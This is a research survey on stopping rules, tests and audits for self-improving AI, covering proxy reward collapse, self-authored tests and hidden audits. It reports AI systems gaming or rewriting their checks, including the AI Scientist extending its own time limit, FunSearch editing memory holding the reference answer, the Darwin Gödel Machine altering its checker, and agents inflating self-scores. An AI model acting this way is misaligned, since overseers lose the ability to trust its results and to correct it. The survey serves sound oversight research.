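*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward without observing that reward. The paper studies decision problems in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions according to a policy. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point $\eta$, and the points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and policies that lie further in that direction earn more reward.

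Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the true reward and the proxy after projecting both onto the space that the region occupies. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Below 90°, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Optimization usually starts inside the region with such steps, but eventually it reaches a side and has to move along it. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward falls. Each further side that optimization reaches bends the path more.

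Suppose we know that the angle is at most $\theta$. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the projected proxy, we should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert .$$

The left side is the proxy reward the next step would gain per unit of distance, so the rule fires when the proxy reward grows too slowly for the distance covered.

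A problem with two states and two actions gives a two-dimensional region, which we can picture on paper. Let the proxy have length 1 and point straight up, and let $\theta$ be 30°, so that the threshold is 0.5. The path goes straight up, then along a side that leans 50° to the right, then along one that leans 80° to the right. The table gives the change in reward per unit of distance for the proxy and for three possible true rewards, also of length 1:

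| Stretch of the path | Proxy | True reward 30° left of proxy | True reward 30° right of proxy | True reward 45° left of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 50° to the right | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| 80° to the right | 0.17 | −0.34 | 0.64 | −0.57 |

The rule stops before the last stretch because the proxy's gain there drops below 0.5. If the true reward points 30° to the left of the proxy, this is exactly the right moment to stop. If it points 30° to the right, the rule stops too early, because the last stretch would still have been useful. If the angle is really 45°, the bound was wrong, and the rule allows a stretch on which the true reward falls.

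Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, random decision problems and other small environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. They had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Stopping early lost, on average, between 10% of the true reward (in the random problems) and 44% (in a task where the agent walks beside a cliff). In half of the random problems the loss was close to zero, but in a few it was nearly total. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

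The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ is an upper bound on the angle between the projected rewards. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. Self-modification can invalidate the bound without changing either reward, because the projection depends on what the agent's actions do. For example, a delivery robot might be rewarded for speed, while its owners also care about pedestrians. On a closed track without pedestrians, the two goals agree. If the robot learns to open the gate, its reward function stays the same, but the angle may now be large. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data behind the proxy or from occasional expert judgement. For a self-modifying system, people would have to repeat the estimate after every change to what the system can do.

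Later work has looked for limits that are easier to calculate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a proxy built from $M$ comparisons, such as "this answer is better than that one", and a budget $K$ that limits how far training may move a model's outputs from those of the original model. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which justifies only about twice the budget. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In their model, the comparisons carry no information about answers that don't appear in them, so the old data doesn't help when a system starts to produce new kinds of answers.

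*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a proxy can still be useful, however little information it contains about the true reward, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A proxy that worked well for one version of a self-improving system may therefore be dangerous in a more capable successor.

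### Models that grade themselves

A metric can stop tracking what it was chosen for when a language model trains on its own judgements, because the model produces the metric. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model with 7 billion parameters write 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems at every training step. They used no human labels. Instead, they treated the most common answer to each problem as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it. As the model changed, its majority answers changed too, and so did the standard used to score it.

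At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not seen. On the hardest training set, with 17,398 problems, the peak came after about 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The internal reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Because these answers agreed with each other, they earned almost the full reward. A rule that halts training when the reward falls would not have stopped it at the collapse, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have selected a collapsed model.

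*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this happens. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, the probability would become

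$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 40% grows to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, it changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more certain of what it already believed.

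In a comparison of five rewards that a model can generate for itself, performance rose and then fell with each one. Even with the most stable settings tested, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. It did not collapse within 600 steps when the training set had at most 128 problems, perhaps because the model then learned isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. A fixed limit on steps is hard to choose in advance because the time to collapse depends on the model. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took from 14 to 195 steps.

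The internal reward can rise in a healthy run as well as a failing one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that the reward also rose in a network that started out very confident, but that network's accuracy on new inputs stayed far above chance. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain why majority votes can sometimes replace true answers, describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

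A small set of problems with known answers would have been enough to stop in time. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the hardest training set, about 174 problems. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so stopping there kept almost all of the gain. This worked because the answers played no part in the reward and the model could not change them. Reusing the same held-out problems for many decisions, however, makes the results on them less reliable. Training against majority answers from the original model also prevented the collapse, with similar performance.

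Warning signs that need no labels are less dependable. Shafayat et al. found that the model's outputs diverged sharply from the original model's only as accuracy began to fall. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tracked how quickly a model's responses spread into new territory. This rate surged as accuracy dropped in most runs and after the drop in the rest, so it would mainly have helped explain the collapse afterwards. He et al. say their proposed "Model Collapse Step" requires no true answers, but they define it by the accuracy of the reward, which they measure against true answers.

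The best result of this kind comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), where language-model agents earned extra reward for predictions and learned to make things predictable. The paper's alarm combines falling variety in the agent's outputs, near-perfect prediction and output lengths close to the limit. Its thresholds were set using four earlier collapses and then kept fixed. It detected three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. These results are encouraging, but three collapses are few, and an alarm fitted to one kind of failure may miss another. In work by He and colleagues, one reward made answers too short and others made them repetitive, so an alarm that requires long outputs would have missed the short ones.

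Even an accurate signal isn't enough to decide when to stop. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The accuracy of its reward fell around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting its checker, and then recovered while real performance kept rising. A rule that stopped training at the drop would have ended a successful run. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), by contrast, waiting would have gained nothing, because the true reward of a legal reasoning model stayed near zero throughout while its proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The correlation between the two rewards also stayed near zero, which would have been a good reason to stop, but calculating it required the true reward.

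### When improvement levels off

People often stop a process when it no longer improves. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when this is the best policy for a language model that repeatedly revises a piece of code. Each round costs money, and the software keeps the best version so far. If a perfect score of 1 is worth $1 and a round costs one cent, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.01. Because the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to stop above some threshold. They ran three models for ten rounds on 50 tasks and found most of the improvement in the first three or four rounds. The threshold policy assumes that the relation between the present score and the next one stays the same, which is reasonable for a fixed model with fixed tools.

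Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask what a plateau means if the tools can change. Their starting point is simple arithmetic. Suppose quality cannot exceed a ceiling $B$, the process starts at $V_0$, and round $t$ brings an expected gain of $\eta_t > 0$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq B - V_0 ,$$

so the gains must shrink towards zero. With a start of 0.4 and a ceiling of 1, at most twelve rounds can each gain 0.05. Gains can stay above a fixed minimum forever only if there is no fixed ceiling.

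The ceiling depends on which changes the system can reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a coding agent can enlarge this set while its model stays fixed, by rewriting its scaffold (the software around the model, including tools, tests and prompts). In their example, an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, and can then make repairs that it previously had no way to check. The frozen model still sets a final ceiling, but the agent may level off well below it and then start improving again. We should expect a plateau while the set of reachable changes is fixed, but we can infer little from it about what happens after the system enlarges that set.

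A rule that halts on a plateau may therefore stop a system too soon, as with grokking. The more serious mistake is to leave a system running because it seems unable to improve much further. The inequality limits the total gain but not its timing, so a large jump can follow a hundred rounds of almost no gain. A benchmark whose top score is 100% also levels off as a system approaches that score, even if the underlying ability is still improving.

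Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present the growth of the reachable set as a hypothesis. They found that gains shrank when agents revised their own work on 55 software-repair tasks, and that the amount of changed code fell from one saved change to the next in 401 real development sessions with AI. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same decline, so the decline does not show that a fixed set of reachable changes is the cause. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add one capability to the scaffold at a time and measure the gains per round. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved with a frozen model, which offers some support for the hypothesis, but its designers did not separate the effect of newly reachable changes from that of longer search. A plateau rule should at least restart its patience window whenever the system acquires a new tool.

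### Old test results under new conditions

An evaluation can also go out of date when the world around a system changes. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited programs that decide whether an agent may act. The original program checked for permission before every protected action. To save computation, one edited version stored the permission and checked again only when a version number changed. It passed every test. The experimenters then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the version number. The edited program kept allowing actions after permission was withdrawn, while the original was still correct.

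This was common with one of the three editing models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 24 programs it had edited, all of which had passed the full initial tests, 22 became unsafe under new rules of this kind. Self-improving systems often keep an archive of earlier programs and their scores. In 22 of 48 archives, ranking by the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place, even though the archive also contained a correct one. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead retested the stored programs and continued the search, all 48 selected programs passed the updated tests, but independently written tests showed that three were still unsafe.

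Retesting only the programs that served as starting points for further edits left the number of unsafe programs in use at 132 of 432. Retesting programs before they ran reduced that number to zero on the updated tests.

The experiments also show a weakness in acceptance gates, because refusing a change is safe only if the current version is safe. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, so keeping the current program left an unsafe one running. Going back to the original fixed the problem every time, but the original can become outdated too. After one rule change, every stored program failed, and the only safe choice was to pause until an editor produced a program that passed. An acceptance gate therefore also needs a stopping rule for when nothing passes.

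Self-improvement was still beneficial with these precautions in place. In a separate study without new rules, programs under either safeguard, full testing or reverting to an earlier version that still passed, all ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. However, the tasks were small, and the experimenters supplied the new rules and matching tests as soon as conditions changed. Outside an experiment, someone first has to notice that an old test result no longer applies.

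## When the system can change the tests that measure it

Test results also lose their meaning when the system changes the test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, reached a two-hour time limit in 2024 and edited its own code to extend it to four hours. In 2025, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its score by changing what the checker looked for.

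The AI Scientist's developers found its edits easy to spot and patch. They also asked how oversight could keep up with a more devious agent.

### Exploiting a test and rewriting it

A system exploits a test when it adapts its behaviour to a fixed test, and rewrites a test when it changes the measuring pipeline.

Dharna and colleagues collected examples of both. One team built a program that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe replies, and a second model scored the replies. The search found prompts so unusual that the unaltered scoring model mistook safe replies for unsafe ones, and the collection filled up with attacks that did not work. The team replaced the scoring model with a judge that made comparisons instead of giving scores and was harder to fool. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that evolves code to solve mathematical problems, altered the test itself.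 It found where the computer's memory held the reference answer and changed that memory to make the answer easier to reach.

A better test helps against exploitation but not rewriting, since the system can rewrite that test too. Preventing rewriting requires a barrier between the system and the test. A barrier does not stop exploitation, but a second test not used in the search can reveal it. The main coding runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine passed such a check. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

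### Agents that write their own tests

FunSearch and the AI Scientist changed things their developers expected them to leave alone. Developers have some other agents write their own tests, because people cannot write a new specification after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, by Guo, Cao and colleagues, examines what happens to those tests.

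Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The experimenters then measured how well the final program played in 30 complete games that the model never had access to. These hidden games also changed the conditions, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

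The final self-score was at least 0.70 for all 35 pairs of model and game, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect 1.00 on every game. Its program for Seaquest, a submarine game, scored 0 in the hidden games, where random play scores about 68 and people score about 42,000.

Six of the 15 programs were for Pong and scored −21.0, the lowest possible score and only slightly below the random score of −20.7. The other nine are clearer failures. The changed conditions may also explain part of the gap, because even a careful tester could overlook conditions it didn't know about, but that explanation is less likely for programs that scored nothing.

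Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a failure to discover, the model never finds a good program, but its tests are so easy that they reveal nothing to fix. In a failure to retain, the model finds a good program and later overwrites it. On the game Breakout, a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. It passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, so a stopping rule based on the self-score would have had no basis for stopping at any of these points.

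A system can make its tests unreliable without intending to cheat. For example, a model that misjudges how a ball bounces may write the same mistake into both the program and the test, so the program passes.

The experimenters tried two ways of making the self-written tests stricter. One rule prohibited changes that visibly weakened the tests. The other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of six models had a lower average score on Breakout than with no rule. A model can satisfy the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely occur in the game, and it can satisfy the second with a program much worse than its current one. Neither rule compares the new program with the current one under conditions that the model did not choose.

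### What the agent's own evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a lower limit on the errors of any gate that uses only the evidence available to the agent. Let $P_+$ describe how likely each possible body of evidence is when a change is harmless, and $P_-$ how likely it is when the change makes the system worse. The gate refuses a change if the evidence falls in some set $R$. Its rate of false refusals is $\alpha = P_+(R)$, and its rate of false acceptances is $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding them gives

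$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big(P_-(R) - P_+(R)\big) \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_+$ and $P_-$ give to the same event. It measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Suppose the only evidence is one test, which 95% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones pass. The distance between the two sets of results is the difference in pass rates, 0.05. For any gate that relies on this test, the share of harmless changes it refuses and the share of harmful changes it accepts must therefore add up to at least 95%. A gate that accepts every change that passes refuses 5% of harmless changes and accepts 90% of harmful ones.

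More tests help if they fail independently. With a hundred independent tests of the same quality, the best gate refuses any change that fails eight or more, and its two error rates add up to about 33%. But if all hundred tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, they pass or fail together, and the sum stays at 95%.

The inequality also applies to a stopping rule if we read "refuse" as "fire". Then $\alpha$ is the chance of a needless stop and $\beta$ is the chance that the rule fails to fire when it should. Unlike the theorem on gates, which limits what programs can compute, this limit also applies to a person who sees only the same evidence. Self-written tests can still be useful, and their value depends on how far apart the two distributions are.

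### A hidden audit

Additional evidence from outside the agent can increase that distance. Guo and colleagues added an external audit, a set of hidden games that the surrounding software plays with both the current program and the proposed one. Their design has four conditions:

- The software fixes the games and conditions, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
- The agent has no access to the games or the scores, so it cannot adapt to them.
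- The agent learns only whether the software accepted its change, because a numerical score could become a new target.
- If the software refuses a change, the previous program and tests both stay in place.

The audit allows a small loss, to avoid refusing good programs because of chance. If the current program has the audit score $b$ and the candidate has $c$, the software accepts the candidate when

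$$c \geq b - \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho\,|b|).$$

For example, if the relative margin $\rho$ is 10%, the current score is 14 and $\delta_{\min}$ is very small, any candidate that scores at least 12.6 passes. The audit therefore blocks large losses but does not require improvement, so small losses can add up.

The audit never used the hidden games that measured the final result. The table shows the average final score on Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and people score 30.5.

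| Model | No protection | No weaker tests | Beat a trivial baseline | Own tests with rollback | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
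| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with the hidden audit than without protection, and Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human score. Telling the models their audit scores after a refusal never improved their results and sometimes made them worse. But results varied widely between runs. The best and worst of Doubao's three audited runs were 52 points apart, so its fall from 35.1 to 12.7 is weak evidence on its own for keeping the scores secret.

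The conditions in the table did not all use the same number of proposals, so the audited runs might have benefited from a longer search. A smaller comparison of four models used equal numbers of proposals. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to go back to the previous version, and 15.4 with the audit. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to go back, and the audit added 1.5 points. Self-written tests did better here than in the main table, where the same arrangement scored worse than no protection for three of the five models that finished.

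On three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons and lowered it in one. The remaining two were ties in Pong, where both models stayed at −21 with or without the audit. An audit can only choose among the programs a model proposes, so it helps the model keep a good program but not find one.

The audit can also lead to the wrong choice. In one run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 when the software accepted a new program, while the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The software rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. These rejections prevented further losses, but they also kept the worse of the two accepted programs in place. Self-improvement had in effect stopped, although no rule required the model to stop proposing changes.

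That mistake came from testing on a limited number of games. Another kind occurs when the audit shares a bias with the test that guides the system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyse this in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026). Let $b(S)$ be the amount by which the guiding judge systematically overrates a system $S$, and let $\lambda$ be the share of this bias that the audit has in common with the judge. If the audit's other errors average out, it overstates the true gain by

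$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(S_{\text{initial}})\big].$$

Suppose the judge is a language model that overrates confident answers, and that self-improvement under this judge has increased the overrating by 10 points. An audit that shares half of the bias overstates the gain by 5 points on average, even if all its questions are new. Using a model from a different developer may not help. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which a judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted. The Atari audit avoids this problem because it uses the game's own score.

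Many studies only partly separate the final test from the search, or don't state how fully they did so. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 90% tested the result beyond the tasks used in development, if studies with partial or unstated separation are included. Only 60% tested it on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes.

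### When the people's test is wrong

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. Any mistakes the designers made in that part would also remain. Wang's *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which describes one experiment with a simulated household robot, shows how many mistakes there can be.

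Coding agents wrote and revised a robot's software for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. People could repair the harness, which included the evaluators, tests, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's body, but could not write robot code. They made 113 repairs, about two for every skill change that passed the tests. The robot never completed the fridge task.

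The agent could exploit some of the faults. For much of the experiment, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the target was exactly on the surface of the sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the target was within a millimetre of the surface, but the arm could not grasp it. The description of the robot also left out its torso lift, which would have brought the top shelf within reach.

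Another fault in the evaluator led the agent to work on the wrong problem. The mustard and mayonnaise started out of view, but the evaluator's reports did not mention this, so the agent kept changing how the robot chose among the objects it could see. After people corrected the report, the agent asked for a model that plans where to look, fixed a bug in it and used it to build a searching skill. By round 16 the robot looked around when it could not find its target. With the original evaluator, the agent might have kept working on the wrong problem indefinitely.

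The acceptance tests wrongly rejected some changes and wrongly approved others. One test required a change to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures of a given kind, but often there were only two recordings, so a change that fixed one of them failed. Other tests approved about two dozen changes because the changes worked on the same recordings the agent had used to write them. When the researchers repeated tests in which the old and new software had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

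No obvious stopping rule would have handled this well. A rule based on the number of accepted changes would have let the process continue, because that number kept rising. A rule that stopped the process after 20 rounds without success on the fridge task would have ended it at round 20, soon after the agent had learned to search, and would not have shown whether the agent or the harness caused the failures. Even success was an unreliable measure. On a simpler task, putting an object in the sink, most of the successes were accidents in which the robot dropped the object and it fell in.

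The agents could still help find faults in the harness. When an agent declined to make a change and explained why, it had often found a real fault. People can use such reports without giving the agent permission to edit the test. Wang also proposes letting agents suggest changes to the harness. The software would replay the archive under each suggested change and show which past decisions would come out differently, and why. Nobody has tried this. The experiment was a single run without a control group, so it does not show how much any one repair mattered.

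### Telling a better system from an easier test

Repairing a test has a cost, because scores from before and after the repair may not be comparable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends keeping old versions of the system and scoring them with both the old and the new evaluator. With $S_t$ for the system and $P_t$ for the pipeline, we can then split the change in the reading into two parts:

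$$r_{t+1} - r_t = \underbrace{P_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) - P_{t+1}(S_t)}_{\text{change in the system}} + \underbrace{P_{t+1}(S_t) - P_t(S_t)}_{\text{change in the test}} .$$

Here is an invented example in which a higher score is better:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 75 |
| New version | 54 | 70 |

The reported score rises from 60 to 70 because the new test is 15 points easier. The new version scores 5 points lower than the old one on the new test and 6 points lower on the old test. A rule that halts the system when its score falls would not fire on the reported scores, but it would fire if people compared both versions on either test.

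The two tests may also rank the versions differently, perhaps because the new test covers a danger that the old one missed. Rescoring cannot show which ranking is right, so somebody has to decide which test is closer to the target. A fixed test is good for comparisons over time, but it may miss new kinds of failure. A test updated to catch them may find more failures even if the system has become no more dangerous. When a new test reveals a failure, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* therefore recommends running the test on saved versions too, because the failure may have been there all along.

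Fixing a faulty test does not fix a system that has already passed it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both another agent and its own editing method. The experimenters included benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which normal software rejects. The editing agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. People who find a fault in a test therefore also need to recheck the changes that passed it.

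### Evaluators that change in steps

Some designs, such as *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), let the evaluator improve with the system but keep the evaluator fixed for a period. "Red Queen" refers to the biological hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

The search runs in stages called epochs. During an epoch, one fixed evaluator, such as a model that reviews code, grades all the agents. The search also develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code review, the examples are patches that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

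The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, a low percentile of the values plausible given the results so far. With the 5th percentile, an evaluator that judged 70 of 100 examples correctly gets about 62%. One that judged 8 of 10 correctly gets only 53%, despite its higher raw accuracy, because ten examples leave more uncertainty. If every estimate is within 2 percentage points of the evaluator's score on the whole anchor, the winner is at most 4 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

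After the evaluator is replaced, the software erases every score that depended on the old one, and the new evaluator grades earlier agents again when the search returns to them. In a control run without this erasure, the ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the old evaluator's scores continued to guide the search.

On coding tasks, the benchmark's own tests remained part of the score. The best agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. These figures are comparable because both agents were given the same test.

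Scores are harder to interpret for agents that write scientific papers. The anchor contains papers that people accepted or rejected, so it can be used to measure how good a reviewer is but not how good a newly written paper is. Chen and colleagues point out that such an anchor makes evaluators comparable across epochs, but not the work they grade. Iacob and colleagues therefore name a best writer only within each epoch, and afterwards they had four model reviewers judge the selected writers. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, against 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. But their individual acceptance rates for the best writer were 5%, 31%, 40% and 86%, so the average is a poor guide to the quality of the papers.

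The scores also dropped when a stricter evaluator replaced the previous one, and then climbed again. A rule that stops the system when scores fall would have to account for each replacement. If it did so by ignoring the drop, it might also miss a real decline that happened at the same time.

One reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search did well on the anchor but accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this leniency, Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers in their own search for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two groups about equally and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, though it was less accurate on the anchor than the lenient reviewer. People had decided that equal treatment was worth some loss of accuracy. So this system depends on human labels, scoring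 software that the agents cannot edit, and human decisions about what the labels leave out.

In *VeriEvolve* (2026), Li, Yuksel and colleagues try to have models build the evaluator. Their tasks include changes to files and databases, for which people normally need several hours to write one reliable checker. One model reads the task's instruction and produces examples of correct and incorrect results, and another writes a program to tell them apart. This evaluator stays fixed while agents search for a better way to do the task. Between searches, the models may revise it, but a revision must preserve all earlier verdicts.

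On 30 file tasks, the evaluators agreed with an independent checker on all 141 examples that the models had produced for them, but on only 113 of 122 results that other agents produced later. The second figure is the better measure because the evaluators' makers had not written those cases. A weaker model completed 6 tasks without the evaluators and 18 with them as a guide. The evaluators also accepted three wrong results. In one of these, the task required placeholder files in eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five.

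A comparison with a stronger model's correct result was enough to repair the evaluator in all three cases. But the independent checker had identified the three mistakes, confirmed that the stronger model's results were correct, and decided which evaluators were good enough to use. Li and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and observe that other systems with changing evaluators, including the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also rely on something external. They considered one substitute: flagging a result for inspection whenever the weaker and stronger models produce different results and the evaluator accepts both. This would have caught all three mistakes but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

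## How errors add up over many rounds of checking

A useless or harmful change can pass a test by luck, even if the system cannot alter the test. A self-modifying system may face such a test hundreds of times, and each change it keeps becomes the starting point for the next. Statisticians have methods for limiting errors in a long series of decisions, and since 2025 several groups have applied these methods to self-improving systems.

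### Stopping times

In probability theory, a stopping time is the time at which a rule triggers a stop, where the rule uses only what has been observed so far. Let $\mathcal{F}_t$ be everything observed up to time $t$. Then $\tau$ is a stopping time if, for every $t$, $\mathcal{F}_t$ is enough to determine whether $\tau \leq t$. The patience rule from neural-network training meets this condition because it triggers a stop after three poor rounds in a row. A rule that stops at the round with the lowest error does not, because identifying that round requires results from later rounds.

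The optional stopping theorem shows that no stopping time gives the player an advantage in a fair game with a time limit. Someone who bets on coin tosses and quits when ahead still only breaks even on average, because occasional large losses cancel out the frequent small wins. The theorem holds even if earlier results influence later bets, as long as each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far.

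Self-modification makes this condition harder to meet. Keeping a change affects which changes the system proposes next, which is harmless in itself. But if the system has learned which test items are coming, or has edited the scoring code, the next result will favour its next change even if that change is useless. The rule still uses only past readings, so it remains a stopping time, but the theorem no longer applies. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a broken assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the errors exceed the old limit. They may stay within it, or exceed it by a little or a lot.

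### Looking until the result is good

An ordinary statistical test is designed for an amount of data fixed in advance. If two versions do not differ and people check the result once, a standard test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. If they check at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the test finds a difference, the error rate rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and with unlimited data and checks it approaches 100%.

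Many rounds cause the same trouble even if people look only once per round. Suppose a system proposes 100 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\% ,$$

and on average five pass. Ten such changes already give a 40% chance of an error.

Many self-improving agents have even weaker protection, because they keep any change that raises the score on a small, reused set of problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes such a system as one that "p-hacks itself", after researchers who try many analyses and report whichever one looks significant. In the paper's experiments, small language models solved school-level problems while another model edited their instructions. When no large improvement was available, keeping every change that raised the score meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72%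 and 100% of these brought no gain on fresh problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points.

### An error budget and a bet

One remedy is to treat the 5% as a budget for the whole run. Round $k$ gets the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} = 0.05\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of error in each round. This is true even if the rounds influence each other, as long as each test's chance of error, given the earlier rounds, stays within its share. When we add the shares, all the middle terms cancel, so the total never exceeds 5%, however many rounds there are.

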